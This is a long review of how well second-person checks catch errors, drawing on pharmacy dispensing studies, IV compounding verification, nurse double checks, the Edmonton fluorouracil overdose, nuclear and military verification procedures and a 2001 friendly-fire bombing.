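AHRQ's *Hospital pharmacy medication dispensing is highly accurate, but still inadequate* describes a later study in which Cina, Gandhi and colleagues (2006) observed routine checks in a hospital pharmacy for seven months. Staff filled 140,755 doses in that time, and the researchers found errors in 5,075 (3.6%). Pharmacists detected 4,016 of these faulty doses (79%) and missed 1,059, about four times as many as they would have missed at a 95% detection rate.

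This study is better evidence of what a pharmacist's check achieves in daily work than the planted-error studies are, because the errors arose naturally and the researchers counted the ones that the pharmacists missed. But the result applies only to one pharmacy, and its staff may have taken more care while being observed.

Most of the missed errors were unlikely to hurt anyone, but 249 could have caused harm. Among those, the most common were the wrong drug (36%), the wrong strength (35%) and the wrong form, such as a tablet instead of a liquid (21%). A pharmacist could find all three without clinical judgement, by comparing the product with the order.

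Doctors rated 26 of the errors as potentially life-threatening, and pharmacists missed two of those. If the 26 include the errors that pharmacists caught, the check found 24, or 92%. Based on these small numbers, an overall detection rate may understate how well a check stops the most dangerous errors.

Two-thirds of the doses went to automated cabinets, from which nurses take medicines on the ward. Filling and checking these cabinets is repetitive, which AHRQ suggests can lead to many errors. Grasha similarly found that pharmacists were more prone to mistakes when they had little to do and when they moved from a busy period to a quiet one, even though they cared just as much about their performance.

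Grasha's results also suggest that workplace changes can prevent errors that a second person might repeat. Errors fell by 16% when pharmacists had a bright task light and a magnifying lens, by 24% when a holder kept the prescription near eye level, and by 35% when the pharmacy put exaggerated lettering on product labels. *Double-Checking* quotes Grasha's view that the most important way to make double checks effective is to remove such causes of error, for example screens that show decimal points poorly.

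Feedback also helped people detect errors. Pharmacists who received constructive feedback from the researchers and set themselves a goal of finding more errors improved their ability to detect and prevent them by 103%. Those who only aimed to maintain their performance detected 22% more than a control group without feedback. This fits Cymek's finding that people monitor a shared system better when they expect feedback on their individual performance.

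### Checking a syringe full of air

A pharmacist can see a tablet after a technician has put it in a bottle, but usually can't see a drug that has been injected into a bag of fluid. Many of these drugs are clear liquids, so the bag looks the same whether it contains the right amount, ten times too much or a different drug. The pharmacist who signs for the bag needs another way to check what is in it.

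In the syringe pull-back method, the technician injects the drug into the bag, then pulls the empty syringe's plunger back to the volume supposedly injected. The technician leaves the syringe, which now contains air, beside the drug vial and the bag, and the pharmacist compares the plunger's position with the order.

Suppose an order calls for 4 ml of a drug and a distracted technician injects 8 ml. To show the pharmacist how much was injected, the technician reads the order correctly and pulls the plunger back to 4 ml. The pharmacist sees that the syringe matches the order and approves a bag that contains twice the ordered dose. The check fails even if the pharmacist is alone, unhurried and uninfluenced by conversation, because the technician made both the bag and the evidence about it. Similarly, the customer in Swain and Guttmann's tax example supplies the only record of expenses.

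A check is reliable only if what the checker sees matches what the patient will receive. Recalculating the dose doesn't help when they differ. In the example, a pharmacist who recalculated the volume from the patient's weight would also get 4 ml and find that the syringe matched. An approver who reads an AI agent's summary instead of the action itself has the same problem.

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Lessons from Event Reports* describes a facility that investigated reports of errors in intravenous medicines and identified the pull-back method as the root cause. Staff could not confirm that the volume shown on the syringe was the volume that had gone into the bag. The facility replaced the method with barcode scanning before mixing and photographs of the ingredients.

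Rita Jew, ISMP's president, told Becker's Hospital Review in *Pictures don't cut it for medication safety* that pull-back is becoming rarer, but an estimated 1% to 10% of US hospitals still use it. Uncertainty about what went into a preparation is much more common. In an ISMP survey on sterile compounding (mixing medicines under germ-free conditions), only 52% of respondents said it was always easy to be certain which drugs, diluting fluids and volumes the preparer had used. In more than 600 comments about their biggest challenges, respondents most often complained that a pharmacist can't accurately verify a preparation through an indirect process such as pull-back.

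For pharmacies without compounding technology, ISMP's *Guidelines for Sterile Compounding and the Safe Use of Sterile Compounding Technology* (2022) recommend that the pharmacist check each drug, fluid and volume before the technician adds it to the final container, so the pharmacist sees the filled syringe. This takes more time than pull-back because the technician has to stop and wait for the pharmacist. ISMP also wants the pharmacist to see every vial that went into the preparation, including empty ones. In the 8 ml example, the vial would contain 4 ml less than it should, which an attentive pharmacist could notice.

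### Scanning, photographing and weighing

ISMP regards an intravenous workflow system as the minimum standard for preparing these medicines. The software takes the order from the patient's electronic record, calculates the volumes and leads the technician through each step. The technician scans the barcode on every vial and bag, and the system then records a photograph, a video or a weight.

Scanning identifies the product the technician picked up, so it would catch a wrong vial, but it can't show how much drug the technician drew from the vial.

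A photograph of the filled syringe beside its vial can show how much drug was drawn up. The pharmacist can check it later, or from another building, without holding up the technician. ISMP says the pictures must be clear enough to show the syringe's markings, the names of the drug and fluid, and the expiry dates. But the picture is only useful if the technician takes it before injecting the drug. Jew told Becker's Hospital Review that ISMP had found staff photographing syringes whose plungers they had pulled back after the injection, so the pictures could not confirm how much drug had been injected.

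Weighing a finished bag of intravenous nutrition checks the product itself. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 350 bags for newborn babies at a children's hospital in Jiangxi, China, in *Development and validation of an intelligent weight verification management system*. Such a bag can contain up to 14 ingredients, some in volumes below a millilitre. The hospital's computer multiplied each ingredient's volume by its density, added the results to the weight of the empty container and compared the total with the weight on the scale. Bags passed if they were no more than 1% lighter or 5% heavier than calculated.

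The hospital usually checked bags by measuring the liquid left over from each ingredient and inferring how much had gone into the bag. Like pull-back, this is indirect, but the leftovers at least result from what the technician did, so they can reveal a mistake. Two pharmacists checked the bags, one by measuring leftovers and the other by weighing. Weighing found six faulty bags that the leftovers check missed. Four contained too much of a large-volume fluid, and in the other two the technician had mismeasured sodium chloride or calcium gluconate. Weighing was also quicker, taking 15.4 minutes per bag compared with 28.6.

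The study shows that weighing can find errors that the usual check misses, but not what share of all errors it finds. Measuring that share would require a laboratory analysis of each bag, or planted errors. The published figures also suggest that some serious errors could pass. For example, a bag might have a calculated weight of about 118 g, including 2 ml of concentrated potassium chloride, which can stop the heart in overdose. Leaving out the potassium would make the bag 1.8% lighter. But bags in the study were on average 1.9% heavier than calculated, apparently because the glucose containers varied in how full they were, so a typical bag without its potassium would be almost exactly the calculated weight. A typical bag with a double dose would be about 3.7% too heavy, which is also within the limits.

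Weighing also can't reliably tell similar liquids apart. Tang and colleagues measured densities of 1.059 g/ml for the potassium chloride solution and 1.064 g/ml for the sodium chloride. Swapping 2 ml of one for the other changes the weight by 0.01 g, and their scale was accurate only to 0.1 g. A barcode scan would catch that swap if the technician then drew from the vial they had scanned. Scanning and weighing therefore catch different errors, and a pharmacy that uses only one will predictably miss some.

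Weighing each ingredient separately would make a missing 2 ml far easier to detect, because it would no longer be a small part of a large total. Very small volumes would still be difficult. ISMP notes that every scale has a smallest volume it can measure accurately, and that drug left in the hub of a needle can affect small doses. It asks manufacturers to state the scale's limit and wants the software to reject recipes that call for smaller volumes.

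When ISMP wrote its guidelines, a literature search led to 46 articles for full review, and none focused on errors that could occur despite the technology. Its recommendations on such errors came from a meeting of experts, users, professional bodies and companies that sell the equipment. The recommendations are reasonable precautions, but they don't provide detection rates.

Some of the precautions reintroduce a second checker. When staff add a preparation's recipe to the system, ISMP wants someone else to check it independently before anyone uses it. A wrong volume in a recipe would affect every bag made from it, and each bag would still pass the scanning and weighing checks. Reworking the recipe once, from a reference source, protects all those bags and takes far less time than reworking each dose.

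If a technician prints several patients' labels at once, a correctly mixed bag can get the wrong patient's label. ISMP advises technicians to prepare and label one product at a time, and to scan the final label if it is separate from the one they worked from.

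## Why checkers confirm: interviews, surveys and incident investigations

At the Sydney children's hospital, nurses nearly always fetched a colleague when the policy required a double check, but only about 1% of those checks were independent. Counting checks can't explain why nurses find a colleague and then tell them the answer. Other researchers have looked for reasons by spending long periods on wards, surveying nurses and safety officers, and investigating errors that harmed patients.

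### Two signatures on a crowded ward

Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues studied three children's wards in the north of England for *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (2024). Sutherland, a children's pharmacist, spent 230 hours watching staff and families, and the team did 19 interviews. All three hospitals required two nurses to check most medicines independently, but the nurses usually talked each other through the process instead. One nurse described how a colleague would hold out a bottle, name the drug and the volume, and wait for a yes or no.

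Sutherland and colleagues concluded that primed checks had developed as a practical way to get the two signatures the hospitals required. A nurse short of time can skip the independent work and still have a complete record.

The wards also made it hard for two people to work carefully side by side. The medicine rooms were small, and in one a computer on a trolley took up the space of one person. Nurses prepared most medicines at the nurses' station instead, where phones, doorbells and parents interrupted them. Managers had introduced barcode scanning to enforce the second check, but the laptops were often in use elsewhere, and spilt liquid medicine made some labels unreadable. Nurses overrode the system when it might delay a dose.

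Some of the rules seemed arbitrary to the nurses. At one hospital, a single nurse could give a child an asthma inhaler, but two nurses had to check it if it was used with a spacer, a plastic chamber that helps the child breathe in the drug. Rules like this may encourage nurses to treat the second signature as a formality even when the drug is dangerous. A medication safety officer said the children's service had refused to drop double checks for medicines given by mouth, although no law required them.

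### Familiarity, trust and rank

One nurse in Sutherland's study saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that had been the same for three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is a fair reason not to recalculate the prescribed dose every time, provided the child's condition hasn't changed. But each dose is prepared anew, so a nurse can still pick up the wrong vial or draw up the wrong volume even when the prescription is right.

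Several of the studies Zhao and colleagues reviewed describe similar reasoning. In one, 77 Dutch nurses said they judged the risk informally before deciding whether to ask for a check. They were less likely to ask when they had given the drug recently and more likely when the calculation was difficult. In another, Australian nurses said they were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in their colleague.

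Checking a trusted colleague less closely saves time and usually does no harm, but the laboratory experiments suggested that the colleague's rare mistakes are then more likely to get through.

A junior nurse may also notice a senior colleague's error and say nothing because of the difference in rank. Nurses at a New Zealand children's hospital reported that junior staff were reluctant to challenge senior colleagues and sometimes struggled to find a second checker they considered approachable. In the Australian study, new graduates were less likely to check when senior nurses skipped checks. Hiding the first answer from the second checker doesn't solve this, since a junior nurse who gets a different answer still has to speak up. But it may make speaking up easier, because two different written answers need an explanation regardless of who wrote them.

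Even a nurse who intends to check properly may do it without thinking. *Involuntary automaticity*, a 2009 paper by Toft and Gooderham, discusses Toft and Mascie-Taylor's 2005 argument that someone who constantly repeats the same spoken check can begin to perform it automatically. The mind recognises a familiar task and applies the usual responses without the checker realising. The checker can then miss an error and be firmly convinced that nothing is wrong. Toft and Gooderham think that heavy workloads, tight time limits and stress make this more likely.

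Automatic checking differs from social loafing because the checker hasn't decided to leave the work to someone else. If the argument is right, telling nurses to concentrate harder will do little good, since they can't tell when their attention has lapsed. Calculating a volume and writing it down should be harder to do automatically than saying yes to one. The argument explains how a conscientious nurse could miss an obvious error, but not how often this happens on a ward.

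### What nurses believe about double checks

A Swiss survey suggests that nurses don't see double checks as pointless, which could have been another reason for them to confirm instead of checking independently. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, sent a questionnaire to all 389 cancer nurses at three hospitals, and 274 (70%) replied. The table shows how many agreed with some of the statements, which are shortened here.

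| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I'm certain that I do the double check correctly | 96% |
| I notice when I'm inattentive | 95% |
| It's reassuring that a colleague will check dangerous drugs I have prepared | 95% |
| The added safety justifies the resources | 92% |
| Responsibility is shared in a double check | 49% |
| Two people sometimes make the same mistake | 45% |
| Some colleagues rely too much on the second person | 30% |
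| The check is often a superficial routine | 28% |
| I sometimes rely too much on the second person | 15% |
| We make too many checks | 7% |

Nurses were twice as likely to see over-reliance in their colleagues as in themselves. Nearly all were confident that they would notice their own inattention, but Toft and Mascie-Taylor think a person checking automatically can't notice it. At least one of these views must be partly wrong, and a questionnaire can't show which, because people can report only the lapses they know about.

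Almost every nurse found it reassuring that a colleague would check. Halligan and colleagues suggest that this emotional support may be valuable even if the check doesn't prevent errors. But reassurance may also lead the first nurse to take less care. Armitage asked in the title of a 2008 paper whether double-checking was a "defence against error or contributory factor". Schwappach and colleagues cite the paper as one of two studies in which nurses reported feeling less responsible because someone else would catch their mistakes.

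The Swiss nurses also disagreed about what the check was for. About half agreed that its main purpose was to detect prescribing errors, and 61% agreed that it was to prevent preparation errors. The two purposes require checking against different sources, so two nurses who understood the purpose differently could each assume that the other was checking the source they skipped.

Schwappach, Pfeiffer and Taxis (2016) published another part of the survey, on how nurses carried out the checks. Nurses most often checked jointly, and they strongly preferred whichever kind of check their own workplace used. The team concluded that hospitals needed to do more to put the idea of independence into practice. They were also concerned about how often checks were interrupted and how often checks interrupted other work. A third of the nurses said they often felt distracted when a colleague called them away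 to check something.

If nurses prefer what they are used to, their support for double checks is weak evidence that the checks work. Schwappach and colleagues describe an earlier study in which nurses strongly opposed single checks before their hospital introduced them. A year and a half later, the nurses welcomed single checks and said they felt more accountable. Support for single checks also rose in the Michigan unit. Nurses' opposition may therefore be a smaller obstacle than it first appears to introducing either single checks or independent double checks.

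### Policies that leave out the method

Nurses can believe in double checks without knowing what an independent one involves. According to Schwappach and colleagues, both Armitage and a 2016 study by Hewitt, Chreim and Forster found that health professionals regarded the process as inconsistent. Most of the English policies that Halligan and colleagues analysed did not explain how to do the check. They more often listed the details that both nurses should check, such as the patient, drug and dose. Two nurses can go through such a list together, agree on every item and reasonably think they have followed the policy.

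Halligan's team also surveyed trusts' medication safety officers. Of the 123 they contacted, 48 replied. Asked how often checks followed the policy, 33% said some of the time, 29% said most of the time and only 4% said always. These officers work away from the bedside, so their answers are impressions, and those who replied may have been the most concerned about the subject.

The officers' comments are more informative than the percentages, though only five officers explained why staff depart from policy. One thought that nurses ask a colleague "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?", which would make the colleague read the label. Another said many staff don't understand that the second nurse has to check against the prescription, not against what the first nurse says the patient needs. The same officer thought independent checking came more naturally in pharmacies,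 where the work is more methodical. This officer also thought that making the second nurse log in and sign electronically would take too long.

Halligan and colleagues suspect that after an error with one kind of medicine, a hospital adds that medicine to its double-check list without testing whether a second check helps, because the benefit seems obvious. As the list grows, staff have less time for each check. All 82 policies they analysed required a double check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, and about three-quarters required one for drugs given into a vein. About as many required one for "complex" calculations, but few defined the term.

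The name of the role may also encourage people to confirm. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* reports that pharmacy staff at one trust wanted to replace "second checker" with "second administrator", because they thought the existing term implied a less important person who was there only to confirm.

### A fatal overdose in Edmonton

In July 2006, a 43-year-old woman with advanced cancer received four days' worth of chemotherapy in about four hours at a cancer centre in Edmonton, Canada. Two nurses had checked the pump. The centre asked ISMP Canada, a non-profit that analyses medication errors, to investigate. ISMP Canada's *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) describes how the overdose happened.

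The doctor ordered 5,250 mg of fluorouracil over four days, to be given by a portable pump while the patient was away from the clinic. The order did not include the rate, so the nurse had to work it out. Each millilitre in the bag contained 45.57 mg of the drug. The correct calculation divides the dose by four to get the amount per day, by 24 to get the amount per hour, and by 45.57 to get a volume:

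5,250 ÷ 4 ÷ 24 ÷ 45.57 = 1.2 ml per hour

The nurse did not divide by 24 and got 28.8 ml, the correct volume for a whole day, but entered it into the pump as the volume for one hour. The nurse was new to the unit and had never given a four-day infusion of this drug. A rate of 28.8 ml an hour was not unusual for other infusions in the clinic. The nurse also had another patient to care for and four more to disconnect from their pumps.

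A second nurse came to check on the way to another task. This nurse couldn't find a calculator, so did the calculation mentally and on a scrap of paper, then confirmed the setting and locked the pump. Both nurses signed the medication record, which listed the correct total dose of 5,250 mg but not the incorrect rate.

The patient went back to the residence where she was staying during treatment. Early that evening the pump beeped, and she found the bag empty. She returned to the centre, where the doctor on call said there was no antidote. She felt well at first and preferred not to come in the next day, but she became ill and went into hospital four days after the overdose. She died on 22 August. The coroner attributed her death to fluorouracil poisoning, and ISMP Canada concluded that cisplatin, a second chemotherapy drug she had received as planned, had added to the harm.

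### Why 28.8 looked right

After calculating the rate, the first nurse noticed that 28.8 matched a number on the pharmacy label. The label prominently displayed the volume per 24 hours, followed by the correct hourly rate in brackets. ISMP Canada calls this an opportunity for false confirmation.

Most arithmetic slips would have produced a number that wasn't on the label. Dividing by five days instead of four, for example, gives 0.96 ml an hour, and the mismatch might have made the nurse start again. But 28.8 is an intermediate result in the correct calculation, and the pharmacy had printed it on the label, so anyone who stopped one division too early would find their answer there. A three-digit match looks like strong evidence because it is unlikely to happen by chance, but this one confirmed only the part of the calculation that the nurse had done correctly.

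The second nurse saw the same label and a pump already set to 28.8. ISMP Canada judged that the check was "not truly independent", but its report doesn't include the second nurse's calculation, so nobody can say exactly where the check went wrong. The nurse may have divided by four and by 45.57, reached the number on the pump and stopped. Someone who knows the expected answer has little reason to continue after reaching it. Reworking a figure is therefore a much weaker check when the checker can already see the proposed answer.

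Hiding the pump's display might not have been enough. ISMP Canada tested the same model of pump and a similar label with nurses at an Ontario clinic who had not used that pump before. In five full run-throughs, three nurses entered wrong data. One corrected herself after typing 28.8, and another confused milligrams with millilitres. A third set the pump to 28.8 ml an hour, apparently taking the figure straight from the label, and never noticed the error. Two nurses working separately from this label could both have reached 28.8, one by miscalculating and the other by misreading, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm the figure.

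ISMP Canada recommended teaching nurses to test such results with a rough estimate. The bag held about 130 ml, so at roughly 30 ml an hour it would run out in a little over four hours. In the test, an assistant playing the second checker asked the nurse to confirm the rate, and she did. The tester then asked whether 28.8 ml an hour made sense for giving 130 ml over four days, and she said yes. Both questions supplied the figures and invited agreement. Asking her how long the bag would last might have worked better, because she would have had to work out a number herself.

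### Investigating errors and missing the successes

An investigation like this can establish the order of events and how a particular check failed, but not how often such checks fail. Investigators learn about a case because someone was harmed, while a second nurse who spots a wrong rate usually just corrects it without reporting it. Nobody knows how many times a colleague at the Edmonton centre had caught the same mistake, or how many smaller overdoses went unnoticed.

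One successful check came to light only because ISMP Canada was investigating the death. A pharmacist reviewing the same order had made a separate miscalculation. A pharmacy technician discovered it because the pharmacist's figure for the volume of drug to put in the bag didn't match the computer's. The pharmacist and the computer had each produced a figure before anyone compared them. This shows how reworking can succeed, but one success and one failure in the same case aren't enough to estimate a detection rate.

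Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) wrote that no earlier study had assessed which kinds of inconsistency nurses find when they double-check, and set out to observe this in cancer care.

Investigators also know the outcome, which can make every weakness look like a cause. ISMP Canada identified 16 causal factors in the death, including the order, the label, the pump, the workload and the double check. Each is plausible, but a single case can't show how much any one of them mattered. ISMP Canada starts by assuming that anyone in the same circumstances would have had the same result. Its own test suggests this assumption is too strong, since only one nurse in five left the pump at the fatal rate.

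The case for changing the label is nevertheless strong, because the same wrong number came up again at another clinic. ISMP Canada also found seven earlier deaths from similar fluorouracil overdoses. In one of them, the pump was set to 83.3 ml an hour instead of 83.3 mg an hour, so only the unit was wrong. Another patient survived after a pump ran at 48 ml an hour instead of 2, a 24-fold error like the one in Edmonton.

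### What the centre changed

The Edmonton centre removed the 24-hour volume from its labels and added a brightly coloured second label with the information needed to set the pump. It also told patients with portable pumps to stay for an hour after the infusion started, so that another nurse could do a third check. ISMP Canada went further, recommending that doctors include the rate in their orders, so that nurses wouldn't have to calculate it at the bedside, and that both nurses write down their calculations. It also suggested trying out small teams in which nurses knew in advance whose work they would check, instead of being called away from other tasks.

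When an investigator later watched two nurses at the centre set up a fluorouracil pump, neither seemed to use the new label. The first nurse checked the dose figures on the old label with a calculator and took the rate from that label. The second signed after comparing the pump's settings with the same label, a check that would have missed any error in the label.

The Alberta Cancer Board, which ran the centre, decided to stop using programmable pumps for fluorouracil until safer ones became available (Dobish, Greenall and Hyland, 2007, *Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident*). It chose elastomeric pumps, which squeeze the drug out of a stretched balloon at a fixed rate, so nurses don't have to calculate or enter a rate. Nurses still have to choose the right pump, and in three of the seven earlier deaths, staff had used the wrong one.

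## Military and nuclear procedures that require a separate derivation

Most of the English hospital policies that Halligan and colleagues analysed required an independent check without explaining how to do one. US nuclear facilities and armed forces have more detailed written procedures. Some keep the second person away while the first works, and a few require two people to work out the same figure separately. Manuals like these show what an organisation requires, but not what its staff do or how many errors the procedures catch.

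### Checking a valve afterwards or watching it turn

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2026) is the department's current order on how to run its nuclear facilities. Each operator must decide which equipment and situations need independent verification, how staff should do it, and when, if ever, they may use an alternative called concurrent dual verification. The best source for the reasoning behind verification methods is still the department's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), which it has since archived.

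In independent verification, the second person stays away while an operator sets a valve or switch, then comes later and works through the procedure alone, finding the component, reading its label and checking its position. The department is concerned that someone who watches an operator read the procedure, turn the valve and tick the item off will naturally assume the step was done correctly, even if the operator misread the procedure or turned the wrong valve. Separating the two people by time and distance hides the operator's actions as well as the result, and seeing those actions can prime a checker even if nobody speaks.

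The verifier is also supposed to try turning the valve slightly in the closed direction by hand, which will move an open valve but not a closed one. The department prefers this to reading an indicator light because sensors and displays can fail, and some failures have gone unnoticed for a long time. Voltage on a circuit can also mislead, since it may come from another supply. The pharmacist who approved a bag by looking at a syringe of air similarly relied on indirect evidence.

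For some jobs, a later check would come too late, undo the work, or miss the mistake. To set a partly open valve, an operator may have to close it and count the turns while reopening it. A verifier who repeated this later would be setting the valve again instead of checking it. A wrongly placed temporary electrical connection could shut down critical equipment at once. If a cover's bolts must be tightened in a certain order, a verifier can't tell from the finished cover whether they were.

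Facilities can use concurrent dual verification for these jobs. The two people separately identify the component and agree on the action, and then one watches the other do it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2010), which the 2026 order replaced, used the partly open valve as an example. The verifier confirms that the valve is shut, counts silently as the operator opens it, and records the position separately. If the operator counted aloud, the verifier would hear the answer, much as a nurse does when told "5 units".

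Peer checking is less formal. *Human Performance Tool Spotlight*, a practitioner's guide, describes two people checking together before and during an action and agreeing that it is the right action on the right component. The 2026 order doesn't mention it.

| Method | When the second person checks | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | Later, without having watched | Critical equipment whose position someone can check afterwards |
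| Concurrent dual verification | Before and during the action | Actions that a later check would undo, couldn't assess or would come too late to correct |
| Peer checking | Before and during the action, less formally | Help from a colleague in preventing a slip |

The practitioner's guide defines a peer as someone who knows the task and whom the performer trusts. Trust makes it easier to ask for help, but the experiments on inspection suggest that people may search less carefully when they follow a partner who seems reliable. The advantage of peer checking over a later check is that it can stop a mistake before it has any effect.

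Like ISMP, the U.S. Department of Energy recommends a check by a second person only in some cases. In its 1993 guide, the department advised facilities to verify equipment that matters for nuclear safety, health, the environment or the facility's main work. These checks usually happen when staff take the equipment out of service or put it back. Facilities could exempt a component if a wrong position would do no harm or would be obvious immediately. They could also look for another method if the verifier would receive a significant dose of radiation.

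A verifier who finds a discrepancy must stop and tell a supervisor rather than correct it, because the mistake may be the verifier's own. This could ease the problem of rank that nurses described, since a junior checker only has to report the discrepancy, not win an argument with a senior colleague.

The method still leaves a large source of dependence between the two people, because the department advised verifiers to use the same procedures, drawings and labels as the operator. If a drawing shows the wrong valve, both people will go to the wrong valve, even if they work separately.

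### Two calculations before a reactor starts

Checking a valve means comparing its position with a written requirement, but the U.S. Department of Energy required checkers to reconstruct one calculation. Before starting a reactor, staff estimate where its control rods, which absorb neutrons, will be when the chain reaction begins to sustain itself. The department described at least two incidents in which nobody noticed an error in this estimate until the startup was under way. Staff shut the reactors down, investigated and found the mistakes.

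The department then directed all its reactor facilities to do two independent calculations whenever a startup required the estimate. The responsible manager has to reconcile any difference before the startup. If a computer program does the calculation, two people must separately determine its inputs.

The rule about computers assigns the second person to a step where they can catch errors. Running the same program twice on the same figures would give the same answer, right or wrong. Two people who look up the figures separately may catch a misread table or an outdated value, though not a fault in the program. Similarly, a hospital whose computer calculates doses reliably would gain little from having a nurse repeat the division, but might gain more from having one check the child's weight.

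### Two routes to the same artillery data

A second calculation can also use a different method. Artillery crews often can't see their target, so a fire direction centre turns the target's location into settings for the guns. It can do this with a firing chart, which the U.S. Army's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* (1996) describes as a scaled representation of the ground on which staff plot the guns and the target, then measure the distance and direction between them.

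The other way to solve the gunnery problem is with a computer. By 1970 a gun direction computer was already the U.S. Army's main way of solving it, and manual calculation relied partly on assumed or approximate data. The Army warned that the two methods would not necessarily agree (U.S. Army, 1970). The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCRP 3-10E.4* (2014), which the Corps lists as current, still has step-by-step instructions for solving the problem by hand.

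A centre that uses both methods works out the answer in two different ways. Someone who mistypes a digit into the computer is unlikely to make a matching slip with a ruler on the chart. The two answers should therefore be less likely to share an error than if two people typed the same numbers into the same machine.

But if two correct answers can differ slightly, the staff need a tolerance, which is the largest difference they will accept. Suppose the chart gives a range of 8,020 metres, the computer gives 8,000 and the tolerance is 30 metres. The staff would accept the result because the difference is only 20 metres. If someone had mistyped the data and the computer gave 8,200, the difference of 180 metres would make them stop. An error of only 10 metres could go undetected.

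Direction is harder to judge because the effect of an error grows with distance. Artillery crews measure angles in mils, with 6,400 to a full circle. At 8,000 metres, one mil is about 7.9 metres sideways (2π × 8,000 ÷ 6,400). A disagreement of 3 mils therefore puts the two aiming points about 24 metres apart at that range and 47 metres at twice the distance. A tolerance that is safe for a nearby target may be too loose for a distant one.

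A tighter tolerance catches more real errors but also stops more correct work. The hospital that weighed bags of intravenous nutrition faced the same trade-off.

A mismatch shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Averaging the answers would hide the error, so someone has to go back to the inputs and find out why they differ. If both methods start from the same wrong target location, their answers will match closely, but both will be aimed at the wrong place.

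### Reading back the target's location

Close air support means air attacks on targets near friendly troops. A controller, usually on the ground, gives the aircrew a standard nine-line briefing. The first three lines describe the aircraft's approach. The next three give the target's elevation, description and location, and the last three cover how the target is marked, where friendly troops are and how the aircraft should leave.

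An earlier edition of the US joint manual on close air support, *JP 3-09.3*, requires a spoken or digital readback of the elevation (line 4), the location (line 6) and any restrictions the controller has set. These are the details in which one wrong digit could send the bomb or the aircraft to the wrong place.

Before a guided bomb can use a location, the controller has to measure it and pass it on, and the aircrew have to write it down and enter it into the weapon system. The readback tests more of these steps if the aircrew read from the weapon system's display instead of their handwritten notes, because the controller then learns what location the bomb will use and not just what the aircrew heard.

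| Where the error enters | Readback from notes | Readback from weapon system |
|---|---|---|
| Aircrew mishear the location | Can reveal it | Can reveal it |
| Aircrew enter it wrongly | Misses it | Can reveal it |
| Controller supplies the wrong location | Misses it | Misses it |

This is the difference between a nurse reading a rate from the label and reading it from the pump. Even the better readback is a comparison, and because the controller already knows which digits to expect, they could mishear a wrong number as the correct one, much as the second pharmacist in the interferon case misread the screen.

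The last row of the table is the hardest to deal with because the controller compares the readback with the location they sent. If that location was wrong from the start, an accurate readback will match it, and the comparison won't reveal the error.

### The bombing near Sayd Alim Kalay

That seems to have been the problem on 5 December 2001, when a US B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound bomb on American and allied Afghan troops near Sayd Alim Kalay, north of Kandahar. Pentagon officials initially reported three US soldiers and five Afghan fighters killed and 19 US soldiers wounded (*Defense Department Report, December 5*). The troops had been protecting Hamid Karzai, soon to be Afghanistan's interim leader, and the bomb almost killed him too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*.

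A satellite-guided tail kit steered the bomb to a set of coordinates. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire* reported that such a bomb should land within 13 metres of its target when everything works, and that friendly troops should be at least a quarter of a mile away. Precise guidance makes the coordinates more important, because if they are wrong, the bomb will accurately hit the wrong place.

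StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002) gives the most detailed account of the coordinate error. An Air Force controller used a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the target's location in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy aircraft. A few minutes later he calculated it again in decimal degrees, the format the Air Force wanted. The battery was low, so he replaced it. He didn't know that the receiver would calculate its own position when it came back on, and he passed on those coordinates instead of the target's.

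This explanation is plausible but not firmly established. An unnamed senior defence official gave the press a similar account, and US Central Command had not publicly explained the mix-up at the time. Accounts of the explosion also differ. Pentagon officials first said that the bomb went off about 100 metres from US forces, while the Los Angeles Times reported that it detonated on a group of them. The second version fits the battery explanation better, since a bomb aimed at the receiver's own coordinates should have landed very close to it.

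If the account is right, the wrong location would have looked believable. For example, a target 1 km north of the controller might be at latitude 31° 31′ 08″, which is 31 + 31/60 + 8/3600, or 31.519 degrees in decimals. The controller's latitude would then be 31.510. Both are valid positions in the right area, and they differ only in the third decimal place. The change of format would also have kept anyone from noticing the error by comparing the new digits with the earlier ones.

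A readback could not have corrected this error. Even if the aircrew had heard the coordinates correctly, entered them correctly and read them back from the weapon system, the controller would have heard the same number he had sent. Similarly, an approver can't discover that a document is falsified by comparing an AI agent's action with it, however carefully.

The briefing's line on friendly troops might not have helped either. If a controller describes the troops as 1 km south of the target, an aircrew that has mistaken the troops' position for the target will place them 1 km south of where they really are, which is still consistent with the briefing.

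A separate source could have exposed the error. The controller had worked out the target's location a few minutes earlier, and converting that figure to decimals would have shown that it differed from the new one. A colleague could have plotted the target on a map. An even quicker check would have been to compare the target's coordinates with the team's own position. The two should never match, and here they would have been nearly the same. A computer could do that check every time, without anyone having to work out the target again.

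### Whether people follow the procedures, and whether they work

None of these manuals reports a measured detection rate. In its 1993 guide, the U.S. Department of Energy said industry experience showed that double-checking reduced shutdowns and other unplanned events, but it gave no figures. It also argued that two operators were unlikely to make the same mistake independently, which is true of random slips but not of mistakes caused by an error in a drawing they both use. Swain and Guttmann gave hands-on checks a low miss rate, which fits the department's preference for touching the valve, but that rate was also largely a judgement.

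The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE-HDBK-1214-2014* (2014) advises assessors to observe work as it happens as well as read the records, and to check whether staff really perform independent verification independently. The department evidently doesn't assume that its facilities follow the rules. On hospital wards, it took direct observation to show how seldom nurses checked independently.

The closest figure to a measure of compliance is a count of operating problems. EFCOG (2024), a group of the department's contractors, cites a review of events from 2011 to 2021 at sites run for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. The sites reported an average of 173 events a year related to the conduct of operations, and 71 of these led to a pause in work. The number of events did not fall over the decade, even though sites carried out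 corrective plans after them.

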